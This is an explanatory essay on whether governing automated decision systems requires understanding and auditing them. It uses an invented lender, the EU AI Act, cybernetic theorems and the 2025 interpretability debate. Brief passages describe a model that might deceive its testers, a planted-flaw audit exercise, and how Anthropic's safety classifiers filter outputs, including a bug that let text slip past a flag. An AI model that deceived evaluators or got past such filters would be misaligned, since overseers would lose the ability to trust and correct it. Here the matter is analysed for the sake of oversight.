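# Human oversight of automated decisions: what has to be understood, recorded and open to audit

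## Automated decisions and the people who oversee them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that officials or clerks once made, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare benefit or a place in care. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

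According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so they struggle to tell whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage. Many conclude from this common worry that nobody can govern such a system without being able to understand and audit its decisions. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "govern", "understand" and "audit" mean, and on who has to understand the decisions.

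Here, a decision system is the software, data, rules and staff that together produce decisions about people. The definition extends beyond software because a wrong refusal can come from stale data, a threshold that a manager chose, or a clerk who never opens the file. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. One organisation can be both. The affected person is the person the decision concerns, and the reviewer is the person whose job is to check, confirm or override the output. Governance means setting the system's aims and rules, detecting and correcting departures from them, and answering for the result.

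### An invented lender

A consumer lender will serve as the example throughout. The lender is invented and so are all its figures; they come from no company and no study. It receives 100,000 applications a year and refuses 30,000 of them. Of those refusals 1,800, or 6%, are wrong because the input data were faulty. The lender computes a score for each applicant:

score = 400 + 2 × income − 3 × debt ratio + 5 × years in job

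Income is in thousands of euros a year, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes on existing debts. The lender approves at 410 or above.

An applicant who earns 40,000 euros, spends 30% of it on debts and has held her job for four years scores 400 + 80 − 90 + 20 = 410 and gets the loan. If a credit register still lists a loan she has paid off, raising her recorded debt ratio to 40%, she scores 380 and the lender refuses her. The arithmetic is correct both times, so a person who checks only the arithmetic will not find the mistake.

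The 1,800 figure does not include applicants whom the lender refuses on accurate data but who would have repaid. Their complaint is with the rule itself, so better data would not help them.

### Rules, scores, language models and agents

The EDPS counts systems that run on predefined rules or ordinary programmed logic as automated decision-making, along with those that use AI. These kinds of software differ in ways that matter to the people who oversee them.

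A fixed rule, such as "refuse anyone under 18", is a criterion that people wrote down, and it always gives the same output for the same input. The rule itself is the reason for a refusal. Fixed rules go wrong mostly in cases they don't cover, because the people who write them cannot foresee every case.

A statistical score combines several facts about a person into one number, typically using weights that a program has estimated from past cases. Somebody still has to choose the threshold. The weighted sum explains each refusal, and with three inputs a person can read the explanation directly. For example, each extra percentage point of debt lowers the applicant's score as much as 1,500 euros of income would raise it. The reason for the weights themselves lies in the past cases, which also contain any unfairness in how earlier staff treated those people.

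A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. The lender could give it the whole application and ask for a recommendation. It can use material that the formula cannot, such as a letter explaining a gap in employment. But there are no written criteria to inspect, and the answer can change with the wording of the instruction, the version of the model, and sometimes from one run to the next on the same file. A language model will also give reasons when asked, but these may not describe what actually produced the output. The degree to which they do is called faithfulness.

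An AI agent is software in which a model, usually a language model, chooses and carries out a series of actions. At the lender, it might query the credit register, email the applicant for a payslip, compute the score and send the refusal. The decision is spread over many steps, and an early one, such as choosing which register to query, may settle the outcome before any step that looks like a decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat linked components as one system where their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. They explicitly apply this to agents, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting one credit decision into several modules that look harmless on their own.

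The lender can put constraints on any of these. A constraint is a fixed limit on what a system can do, such as a cap of 20,000 euros on every loan. A filter is a type of constraint, a component that blocks, alters or reroutes inputs or outputs picked out by a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). For example, a filter might send any refusal letter that mentions an illness to a member of the lender's staff.

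### Who decides, and who can step in

Organisations often describe their software as decision support, meaning that it recommends and a person decides. In an automated decision, the output takes effect by itself. This distinction is less clear in practice. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they frequently followed the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the decisions are automated and oversee the system accordingly.

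That seems the right default, so "solely automated decision" here means a decision with no meaningful human involvement, whatever the organisation calls it. European data protection law has its own test for when human involvement counts as meaningful.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles people can have in automated decisions by their causal effect. A human "in the loop" must contribute for the process to produce a decision. With a human "on the loop", the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them.

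The lender refuses about 120 people per working day. With a gate, a refusal letter goes out only after a credit officer signs it. With a switch, each letter goes out at six o'clock unless an officer holds it back. If all the officers were ill, the letters would stop under a gate but go out as usual under a switch. Baum and Laux count a compulsory signature as a gate however routine it has become, so calling a process a gate does not guarantee that anyone has thought about the case.

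The effect of a switch depends on when a person can use it. An officer who can hold a letter before it is sent can still help that applicant, even if the letters wait a day in a batch, whereas an officer who reads the logs every Friday can only change how the system treats next week's applicants. People can also set limits in advance and revise them with experience, for example by barring the use of register data more than 30 days old. Baum and Laux suggest that advance limits may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for the other two arrangements.

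A person's position in the process also doesn't determine how she reaches a judgement. Baum and Laux distinguish a judgement that someone forms independently of the machine from one that she forms through it, as when a surgeon uses a digital overlay to see structures beneath the tissue. A credit officer who reads the payslips before she looks at the score is closer to judging independently than a colleague whose screen opens on "380, refuse". A lender that wants a second opinion is likely to get one only from the first officer.

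Signing cases is also a different job from overseeing the system, though one employee may do both. An officer who signs 120 refusals a day is part of the decision system. Someone overseeing that system would notice, for example, that refusals doubled on Tuesday, suspect an error in the register, and have the authority to stop the run.

### Six words that people confuse

Writers on oversight often use six terms interchangeably, but the terms name different properties, and the lender can have some of them and not others.

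Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. The lender is partly transparent if it publishes its formula and threshold on its website.

Interpretability is a property of the model itself. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from inputs to output without a separate explanation. The lender's formula is interpretable because anyone can work through it by hand, which nobody can do for a neural network with a billion weights.

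Explainability is the capacity to explain to a particular reader why a system gave a particular output. A lender might tell an applicant, "Your recorded debt ratio of 40% took 120 points off your score; at 30% we would have approved the loan." Engineers can produce explanations even for models that are not interpretable, for example by using a second program to estimate which inputs mattered most. The main concern is then whether the explanation is faithful to how the model produced its output.

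Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to its inputs, system version, rules and responsible people. The lender has traceability if staff can show that a refusal on 3 March used a register extract from 28 February, the seventh version of the formula and a threshold that the head of credit set in January.

A system is auditable if an independent party can test claims about its decisions against evidence. Suppose the lender claims that faulty data cause no more than 2% of its refusals. An outside auditor draws 500 refusals at random and compares the recorded inputs with payslips and bank statements. If the claim were true, she would expect about ten errors at most, but at the lender's real rate she will find around thirty. She needs the records for this and perhaps access to the software too. Black-box access only lets her send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access lets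 her inspect the model's internals, such as its weights and activity.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for the result and has to put it right. At the lender, the head of credit has to explain the 1,800 wrong refusals to the regulator, and the company has to reopen them.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue in *Can AI be Auditable?* that auditability does not depend on whether a system is inherently transparent or explainable, although both help an auditor. If the lender published its formula but deleted every application after a week, it would be transparent and interpretable, but no one could audit it. An inspector with access to all its files could audit it even if it kept the formula from the public.

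### What each audience needs to know

Verma and colleagues quote a 2019 recommendation by the EU's expert group on AI that explanations should be "adapted to the stakeholder concerned". Four audiences matter most for decisions about people.

| Audience | Question they face | What they need to know | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Should this output stand? | The inputs and their sources, the main factors, the system's known weak spots, and how to override it | The 40% debt ratio comes from a register extract that is three months old |
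| Regulator or auditor | Does the system do what the organisation claims, and within the law? | Records of many decisions, error rates overall and by group, versions, test results, who is responsible | Faulty data lie behind 1,800 of 30,000 refusals, and most trace back to one source |
| Affected person | Is this decision about me right, and what can I do if it isn't? | That software played a part, which data and reasons counted, how to contest the result | A loan she has repaid sank her score, and this is where to send the proof |
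| Public | Should an organisation use such a system for this purpose at all? | Its purpose and scale, who runs it, how often it errs, what audits have found | The lender scores 100,000 people a year, and 6% of its refusals rest on bad data |

Disclosing more to one audience does not necessarily help another. A complete set of logs would suit the auditor but would not explain the decision to the refused applicant. She needs one sentence about the repaid loan, which would give the auditor no information about the other 1,799 cases.

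### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the main European statute on these questions, regulates AI according to risk. It bans some practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires certain others to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most software alone. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the two routes into the high-risk class. One covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, where the EU product laws listed in Annex I require a third-party check. The other covers the uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services such as credit and public benefits. A provider may claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but never for one that profiles people. High-risk systems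 remain legal, subject to duties that Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) summarises. Providers must manage risks, write technical documentation, assess and declare conformity, and register the system. Deployers must, among other things, inform the people concerned and assign competent human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

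The lender appears to fall under Annex III, which covers the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness. Putting a credit officer at the end of the process would not change that. The European Commission states in its draft guidelines that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and it treats oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. If the lender built the formula itself, it has the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. In the amendment, however, the European Parliament and Council exempted systems already on the market or in service before the start date from these duties until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that leaves its old formula unchanged could remain exempt indefinitely.

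The lender's three weights and a threshold may not count as AI under the Act, which covers software that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". According to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, the Commission excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, and also some uses of linear and logistic regression, the standard methods for estimating weights like the lender's. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues that the second exclusion covers regression only where the purpose is to improve mathematical optimisation, and that the Act applies to regression used for anything else. The formula is therefore probably outside the Act if the lender's staff picked the numbers 2, 3 and 5 themselves, but it would be covered on ICCL's reading if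 a program estimated them from past loans. Wherever the weights came from, an applicant whose record is wrong may also have rights under data protection law, since the EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* judgment, which Baum and Laux cite, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

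## Does governing a system require understanding it?

Written out as an argument, the claim that nobody can govern a decision system without being able to understand and audit its decisions looks like this:

1. An organisation governs a decision system only if it can set the system's aims and rules, detect departures from them, correct those departures and answer for the result.
2. It can do these things only if it understands the system's decisions.
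3. It can answer for the result only if an independent party can audit those decisions.
4. So an organisation governs a decision system only if it understands the decisions and an independent party can audit them.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 only restates the definition of governance. Premise 3 is hard to deny. If the lender tells its regulator that faulty data cause 2% of its refusals, and nobody outside the company can check this, the lender has made a claim without answering for it.

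Premise 2 is the doubtful one, because "understand" has several meanings. Most people would agree that a credit manager has to understand what her scoring system is for and whom it turns away, but far fewer would say she has to understand what each of a billion weights in a neural network contributes. Someone who uses agreement on the first claim to conclude that the lender may not use a neural network has changed the meaning of "understand" partway through the argument.

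### Four things a person can understand

A person can understand a system's purpose and policy, including what it is for, which criteria it applies and which errors its owners would rather make. At the lender, this includes knowing how many reliable customers the company will turn away to avoid one bad loan. She can understand the system's overall behaviour across many cases, such as its error rate for each group of applicants. She can understand its inner mechanism, the steps that turn inputs into an output. Or she can understand the reasons for one decision, the facts and rules that determined the outcome for a particular applicant.

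The lender's staff fully understand the formula, since it is one line of arithmetic, but they could use it for years without learning that 6% of refusals rest on faulty data. If the lender replaced the formula with a neural network that nobody could read, an auditor could still estimate that share from a sample of files. Staff could often find the reason for a single refusal by rerunning the application with, for example, a debt ratio of 30% instead of 40% and seeing whether the decision changed.

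| Task of governance | What someone has to understand | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims and rules | Purpose and policy | Why the threshold is 410 and what it costs good customers |
| Detecting departures | Overall behaviour, compared with the policy | Refusals doubled on Tuesday |
| Correcting one decision | The reasons for that decision | The register still lists a loan that the applicant has repaid |
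| Correcting the system | Where the fault comes from: data, rule, staff or mechanism | Most wrong refusals trace back to one source |
| Answering for the result | Policy, overall behaviour, and the reasons for any decision that someone challenges | The head of credit explains 1,800 wrong refusals to the regulator |

A model's inner mechanism is only one of several places where a fault may lie. If the fault is there, a lender may be able to go back to the previous version of its model without finding out what went wrong inside the new one. But fixing a model without looking inside doesn't always work. If a neural network refuses too many people from one district, removing the postcode may change little, because the network can infer the district from other inputs. Someone then has to retrain the network and test it again, or look inside.

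### Eight disturbances and two responses

People who want a mathematical proof of premise 2 usually turn to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. One result they cite is the law of requisite variety, which *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents as a game. A disturbance occurs, a regulator chooses a response, and a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response gives the outcome. To keep the game from being too easy, Ashby requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so a regulator that always gives the same response gets a different outcome for every disturbance.

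With eight disturbances and two responses, the table might look like this. The letters are outcomes, and bold type marks the regulator's choices.

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | b |
| 2 | b | **a** |
| 3 | **c** | d |
| 4 | d | **c** |
| 5 | **e** | f |
| 6 | f | **e** |
| 7 | **g** | h |
| 8 | h | **g** |

The regulator has reduced eight disturbances to four outcomes (a, c, e and g), the fewest possible. Each outcome appears at most once in a column, so with two columns the regulator can choose it at most twice. Eight choices therefore need at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 different outcomes. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Ashby also writes this with logarithms, as V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses), where V stands for variety. In bits, the minimum for this example is 3 − 1 = 2, which corresponds to four outcomes.

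The limit applies only when no outcome repeats within a column. Ashby shows that if each outcome occurs k times in a column, the minimum drops to r/(k × c). With k = 2, the regulator in the example could reduce the outcomes to two. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this kind of absorption buffering, and rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium, for example, has only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements, yet it usually finds food and escapes poisons.

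An overseer can still use Ashby's law to see what she needs to repair faults. If eight kinds of fault each need their own remedy and her screen has two buttons, she cannot repair them all. She also has to tell the faults apart, because Ashby's regulator needs full knowledge of each disturbance to choose its response. With a stop button, no letter goes out whatever the fault, so the button's column repeats a single outcome and the limit no longer applies. The lender can therefore stop a faulty system before anyone has diagnosed it, although applicants will have to wait for their loans.

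Ashby's regulator needs to know which outcome each response will bring, and this is knowledge of the system's behaviour, which doesn't require a view of the inner mechanism. In the same book's chapter on black boxes, Ashby points out that a child learns to work a door latch by its handle without seeing the parts that connect them. But he also warns that indefinitely many different circuits can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour does not reveal the mechanism, and that an experimenter can learn nothing beyond what the record of inputs and outputs contains. An overseer who relies on behaviour alone has good grounds for confidence about the kinds of cases she has tested, but not about the rest.

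### The good regulator theorem

The other result comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), whose title sounds much like premise 2. The paper describes a system that can be in several states, each with a known probability. A regulator responds to the state, possibly at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which measures how spread out they are and is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

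Suppose a room is cold on half of all mornings and hot on the rest. Heating a cold room or cooling a hot one makes it comfortable, and doing the opposite makes it unbearable. If a regulator cools the room on every hot morning but tosses a coin to choose between heating and cooling on cold ones, the room is comfortable 75% of the time and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.81 bits. If it also heats the room on every cold morning, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero.

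The proof generalises this. If a regulator sometimes got one outcome and sometimes another from the same state, shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator uses just one response for each state. Conant and Ashby consider it a model of the system because it maps each of the system's states to a response.

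That is a very thin sense of "model". In the example, the model is a list with two entries, "cold: heat" and "hot: cool", and nothing about boilers, walls or weather. Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee good results, since a lender that refused everybody would score zero, the lowest possible entropy. They mention other criteria, such as whether each outcome belongs to a set of good ones, but they prove the theorem for entropy.

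Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that the title and summary of the original paper on the theorem may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. A regulator that merely copies a complicated system's state as its response would count as a model, although it has worked nothing out. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the state, whereas real regulators act on partial evidence. Wentworth can remove the assumption of perfect knowledge, but the repaired theorem shows only that an optimal regulator acts as if it had first estimated the system's state, and the regulator need not contain any such estimate. A later post, *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the main result correct but trivial.

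Wentworth then finds conditions under which a regulator does have to build a model. It must decide optimally, it must store some early information until more arrives, storage must be scarce enough that it keeps only the minimum, and the later information must be able to present it with many different problems. Since any of those problems could come up, the regulator has to keep whatever is relevant to each of them, and the smallest sufficient store is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's state. A lender that files records today for complaints it can't yet predict is in a roughly similar position, though it is not an optimal regulator.

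Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the 1970 proof does not establish the claim in its title. They point out that artificial life researchers have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. They prove instead that if an agent can keep itself and its environment within a chosen set of good states, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs that it updates from what it senses. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the agent. The theorem therefore does not imply that a credit manager must understand her software.

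Conant and Ashby make a more helpful side point when they distinguish regulation that responds to errors from regulation that responds to their causes. A cow generates more heat once its blood has cooled, but its skin also senses cold air, so its body can react before the blood temperature drops. Responding to errors alone can never remove all variation, because an error has to happen first. A lender that waits for complaints responds only to errors. One that checks the age of every register extract before scoring acts on a cause, and to do that it has to know that old extracts lead to wrong refusals. This is a good reason to understand where faults come from, which in this case is outside the formula.

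### The case for understanding more

The strongest arguments for premise 2 come from experience with particular systems rather than from theorems. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that machines can act faster than people can follow, so by the time someone realises what a machine is doing, it may be too late to stop it. He concluded that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance, and that people should make sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. His worry applies only weakly to refusal letters that wait in a batch until six o'clock, but it is more serious for an AI agent that queries a register, scores an applicant and sends the refusal within a few seconds.

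In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron described a public benefits system in Colorado into which programmers had coded more than 900 incorrect rules. By mistranslating the state's policy into code, they had in effect made new policy, without any of the procedures that normally apply when officials change the rules. Citron called for audit trails, testing, and hearing officers who explain how far they relied on the software. Any competent programmer could have read the Colorado rules, but an understanding of purpose and policy was missing, and governance needs that kind of understanding most.

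Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) separates three sources of opacity: companies and governments keep systems secret, most people cannot read code, and machine learning produces models whose workings don't fit the way people reason, even when an expert has the full code and data. A regulator can overcome secrecy with legal powers and can hire people who read code, but neither step helps much with a model that no one can follow. Many complaints about "black boxes" in credit or welfare turn out to be about secrecy, and in those cases people who ask to understand the system are really asking for access to it.

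In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Anyone who relies on the explanation therefore has reason to distrust both it and the model. She also denies that a model usually has to be opaque to be accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

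This argument is strong for a lender. The lender's data are a few columns of meaningful facts, and if a readable model does equally well, using an unreadable one gains nothing and makes every later task harder. The argument is weaker when the input is a letter, a photograph or a recording, because simple models tend to do badly on such material. It also shows that an opaque model is often a poor choice, but not that it is impossible to govern.

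### Understanding without opening the box

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) rejects the idea that any decision system is inherently beyond understanding. People build software for a purpose, and whoever deploys it has decided that it is fit for that purpose. Outsiders can demand the reasons for that decision. They can also understand the system through its design goals, inputs, outputs and outcomes, even if its mechanism is hard to follow. In Kroll's view, a company that applies machine learning to data without asking what the result should capture has committed malpractice, and should not be able to use the system's mysteriousness as an excuse.

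In Kroll's credit example, a model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay, because clothing goes with income. The correlation could be strong, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and people could easily exploit the rule by dressing up. Kroll wants the lender to reject such a model during validation, before it decides any cases. He compares this with aviation, where engineers first write down properties that must always hold, such as that the pilot's control moves the wing surface, and then design and test for them.

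Kroll also opposes an individual right to explanation as the remedy for opacity, because explanations of single decisions reveal little about how a system treats whole groups. He is right about groups, but the lender may know from overall figures that 1,800 of its 30,000 refusals are wrong without knowing which ones. To correct them, somebody has to look at the facts behind individual decisions. His claim that controllers always have grounds for thinking their system fit for use also seems generous, given that he admits people often build systems carelessly. The lender's grounds may be only a salesman's assurance, in which case nobody understands the system until someone tests it.

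Cary Coglianese and David Lehr apply a similar idea to public authorities in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). They distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, in which the public can see what government is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, in which government gives reasons for what it does. An agency can give reasons without tracing every calculation, by stating the goal it set for the algorithm, justifying that goal, and presenting evidence that the algorithm achieves it in practice. Coglianese and Lehr think American administrative law would generally accept this. Under their standard, an agency must justify its policy and the algorithm's overall behaviour but needs to explain little about how the algorithm works. This leaves open what the agency should tell a person who says it got her facts wrong.

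Alex John London notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, relying on evidence that it did. He thinks AI in medicine should also be judged on evidence that it works, with careful validation for each specific use. Crooked Timber (2026) recounts that the philosopher Paul Humphreys saw some thirty years ago that a neural network could be useful for gaining scientific knowledge even if nobody could make sense of its internal numbers.

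The comparison with medicine is weaker for credit because lenders see only some of the outcomes. Researchers in a drug trial observe both the patients who get the drug and those who don't. A lender sees whether the people it approves repay, but it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and they have the most reason to complain. It could approve a random sample of applicants just below the threshold and see whether they repay, though it would lose money on some of the loans. If it won't, it has less right than a drug company to say that the mechanism doesn't matter because the system works.

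### Are people any easier to understand?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold software to a standard that no human official meets. Loan officers and judges rely on hunches, misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. They typically explain a decision in a few sentences about the factor that mattered most, and nobody asks them to describe their brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to this everyday kind of explanation for automated decisions. They object to proposals such as one from a House of Lords committee, which would let regulators require more transparent AI in safety-critical fields even if it were less accurate.

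According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues argue that people worry especially about algorithms because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument of Zerilli and colleagues to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if it is, then the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise seems doubtful even if the first is true, because if officials and software are equally opaque, we might reasonably want both to be more transparent. Scale also matters, since a prejudiced credit officer affects only the applications she handles, while a fault in the formula affects all 100,000 applicants in the same way, and none of them can avoid it by getting a different officer. In *Algorithmic and human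 decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh likewise argue that some situations call for higher standards of transparency from algorithms than from people.

Software is easier to test than a human decision-maker in one respect. An auditor can submit the same application to a scoring system a thousand times, changing one fact each time, whereas a credit officer would soon notice the repetition.

### Seeing without being able to act

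Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford are mainly concerned that people treat understanding a system as enough to govern it. In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), they argue that making a system visible does not by itself hold anyone to account, because the people who can see a problem may have no power to change it. An applicant can read the lender's formula on its website, work out that a repaid loan lowered her score by 30 points, and still have nobody to send the proof to. Similarly, a regulator may be able to read every file but have no power to order a correction.

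Disclosure also has drawbacks. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* reviews objections to full transparency, including that it could expose personal data, let people game the algorithm, and weaken a company's competitive edge. Another objection is that disclosure may do little for answerability when the algorithm is inherently opaque. The first three objections are much weaker against disclosure to a regulator than against full public disclosure, because a regulator can keep the information confidential.

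Kroll also treats opacity as a product of the power relationship between those who control a system and those it affects. Premise 2 is therefore incomplete under any reading of "understand". Correcting a departure takes authority as well as the knowledge to detect it, and the person with that knowledge may be a junior analyst who lacks the authority to intervene.

### The 2025 dispute over looking inside AI

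The disagreement about inner mechanism sharpened in spring 2025, in a debate about large AI models in general. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025), who heads Anthropic, a developer of such models, argued that many of the risks of generative AI arise because nobody understands how the models work. An ordinary program does what someone wrote it to do, whereas developers only set the conditions in which a generative model takes shape, much as a gardener does with a plant. Amodei notes that opacity already keeps these models out of some uses, such as mortgage assessments where the law requires explainable decisions.

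Amodei places his hope in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify which internal parts of a model do what. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a mid-sized commercial model, though he thinks even a small model may contain a billion. They had also traced some chains of features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Dallas, Texas and Austin in turn. In another experiment, one team planted a flaw in a model and several of the teams that looked for it found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for methods that detect most problems in a model by 2027.

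*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) replied directly a month later. It treats AI models as complex systems, like the weather or a brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns because tracing every part is infeasible. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would not need to be so large. A summary that short will leave out the rare and awkward cases, which are often where the danger lies.

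Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the poor record of interpretability research. Saliency maps are images that are supposed to highlight the parts of a picture that a model relied on. They barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and their account held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, the technique behind Anthropic's 30 million features, after the technique did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

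A model's size is a convincing reason to doubt that it can be explained completely, but overseers rarely need a complete explanation. For example, the question of whether a credit model uses an applicant's sex has a short answer, however large the model is. The objection about rare cases applies to testing as well, because cases too unusual to appear in a summary are likely to be missing from a test sample too. Hendrycks and Hiscott seem to have the stronger argument about the track record, since one successful exercise with a planted flaw is weak evidence that the same tools will find flaws nobody planted.

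Amodei's best argument is that if a model might deceive its testers, its behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it will do later. He compares relying on that evidence to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't want to rely on outward behaviour alone either. They favour representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons at once. Both sides therefore want white-box access to the most capable models, but they disagree about the scale at which to study them.

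Neither side shows that governing an AI model today requires understanding its mechanism. Amodei himself advises governments against making "AI MRI" compulsory for now, since it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He proposes instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability in testing. But he finds it basically unacceptable for humanity to remain totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work.

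### The version that survives

If "understand" means knowing the inner mechanism, premise 2 is false as a general rule. Organisations can set a policy, notice that a system departs from it, stop the system and reopen decisions without following its internal calculations. A defensible version of the premise would be:

*An organisation can do these things only if its people understand the system's purpose, policy and overall behaviour, can establish the reasons for a decision that someone challenges, and have the authority to act on what they find.*

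The reasons staff need can be fairly modest. To correct the refusal over the repaid loan, they need the debt ratio that the system used, its source, and the fact that the correct ratio would have led to approval. They do not need an account of every neuron, but they need something more reliable than the system's own explanation, since a language model's stated reasons may not reflect what produced its output.

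Governing a system requires understanding its mechanism when evidence about its behaviour cannot settle the question that matters. This can happen because the system behaves differently under test, because the dangerous cases are too rare or too costly to try out, or because engineers cannot remove a fault without knowing what causes it. An AI agent that chooses its own steps may raise all of these difficulties, whereas the lender's formula raises none, and its mechanism is visible anyway.

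The burden of proof should fall on the organisation that wants to use the system. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model and tests it thoroughly on salaried applicants, but has hardly any files from people with seasonal work. It can't work out how the model treats this group from the model's internal workings, and it has little evidence from testing. It can still govern the system by sending those applications to a credit officer instead. If it lets the model decide them anyway, it is not governing those decisions, even if it understands how the model treats salaried applicants.

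## What filters do and what they leave ungoverned

When a lender uses a simple rule to send seasonal workers' applications to a credit officer, that rule is a filter. Nobody has to understand the lender's language model to write it, which makes filters attractive to organisations that use opaque software. If blocking bad outputs were enough to govern a decision system, organisations could do without much of the understanding and auditing discussed so far.

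### From detector to fallback

A filter has four parts. The detector examines an item and gives it a score or labels it a match or no match. The threshold sets how high a score must be to count as a hit. The action is what happens to a hit, such as blocking the item or holding it back. The fallback is what the person gets instead, which might be an answer from a weaker model, a decision by a member of staff, or nothing. At the lender, a detector might estimate the probability that a refusal letter reveals an illness. If the estimate is above 70%, the software holds the letter until an employee has read it.

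A detector can be as simple as a list of banned words. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate one, which Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical and other weapons. The researchers write down categories of permitted and forbidden content, have a language model generate examples of each, translate and rephrase the examples, and train classifiers on the results. Anthropic's blog post about the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the model produces it, repeatedly estimating how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software cuts the answer off.

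The detector and the action it triggers can fail separately. In tests of an early version, a programming error let up to 128 more words or word fragments through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Input filters check a request before the model runs, and output filters check what the model produces. An answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful as a reply to a particular request, so Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the request.

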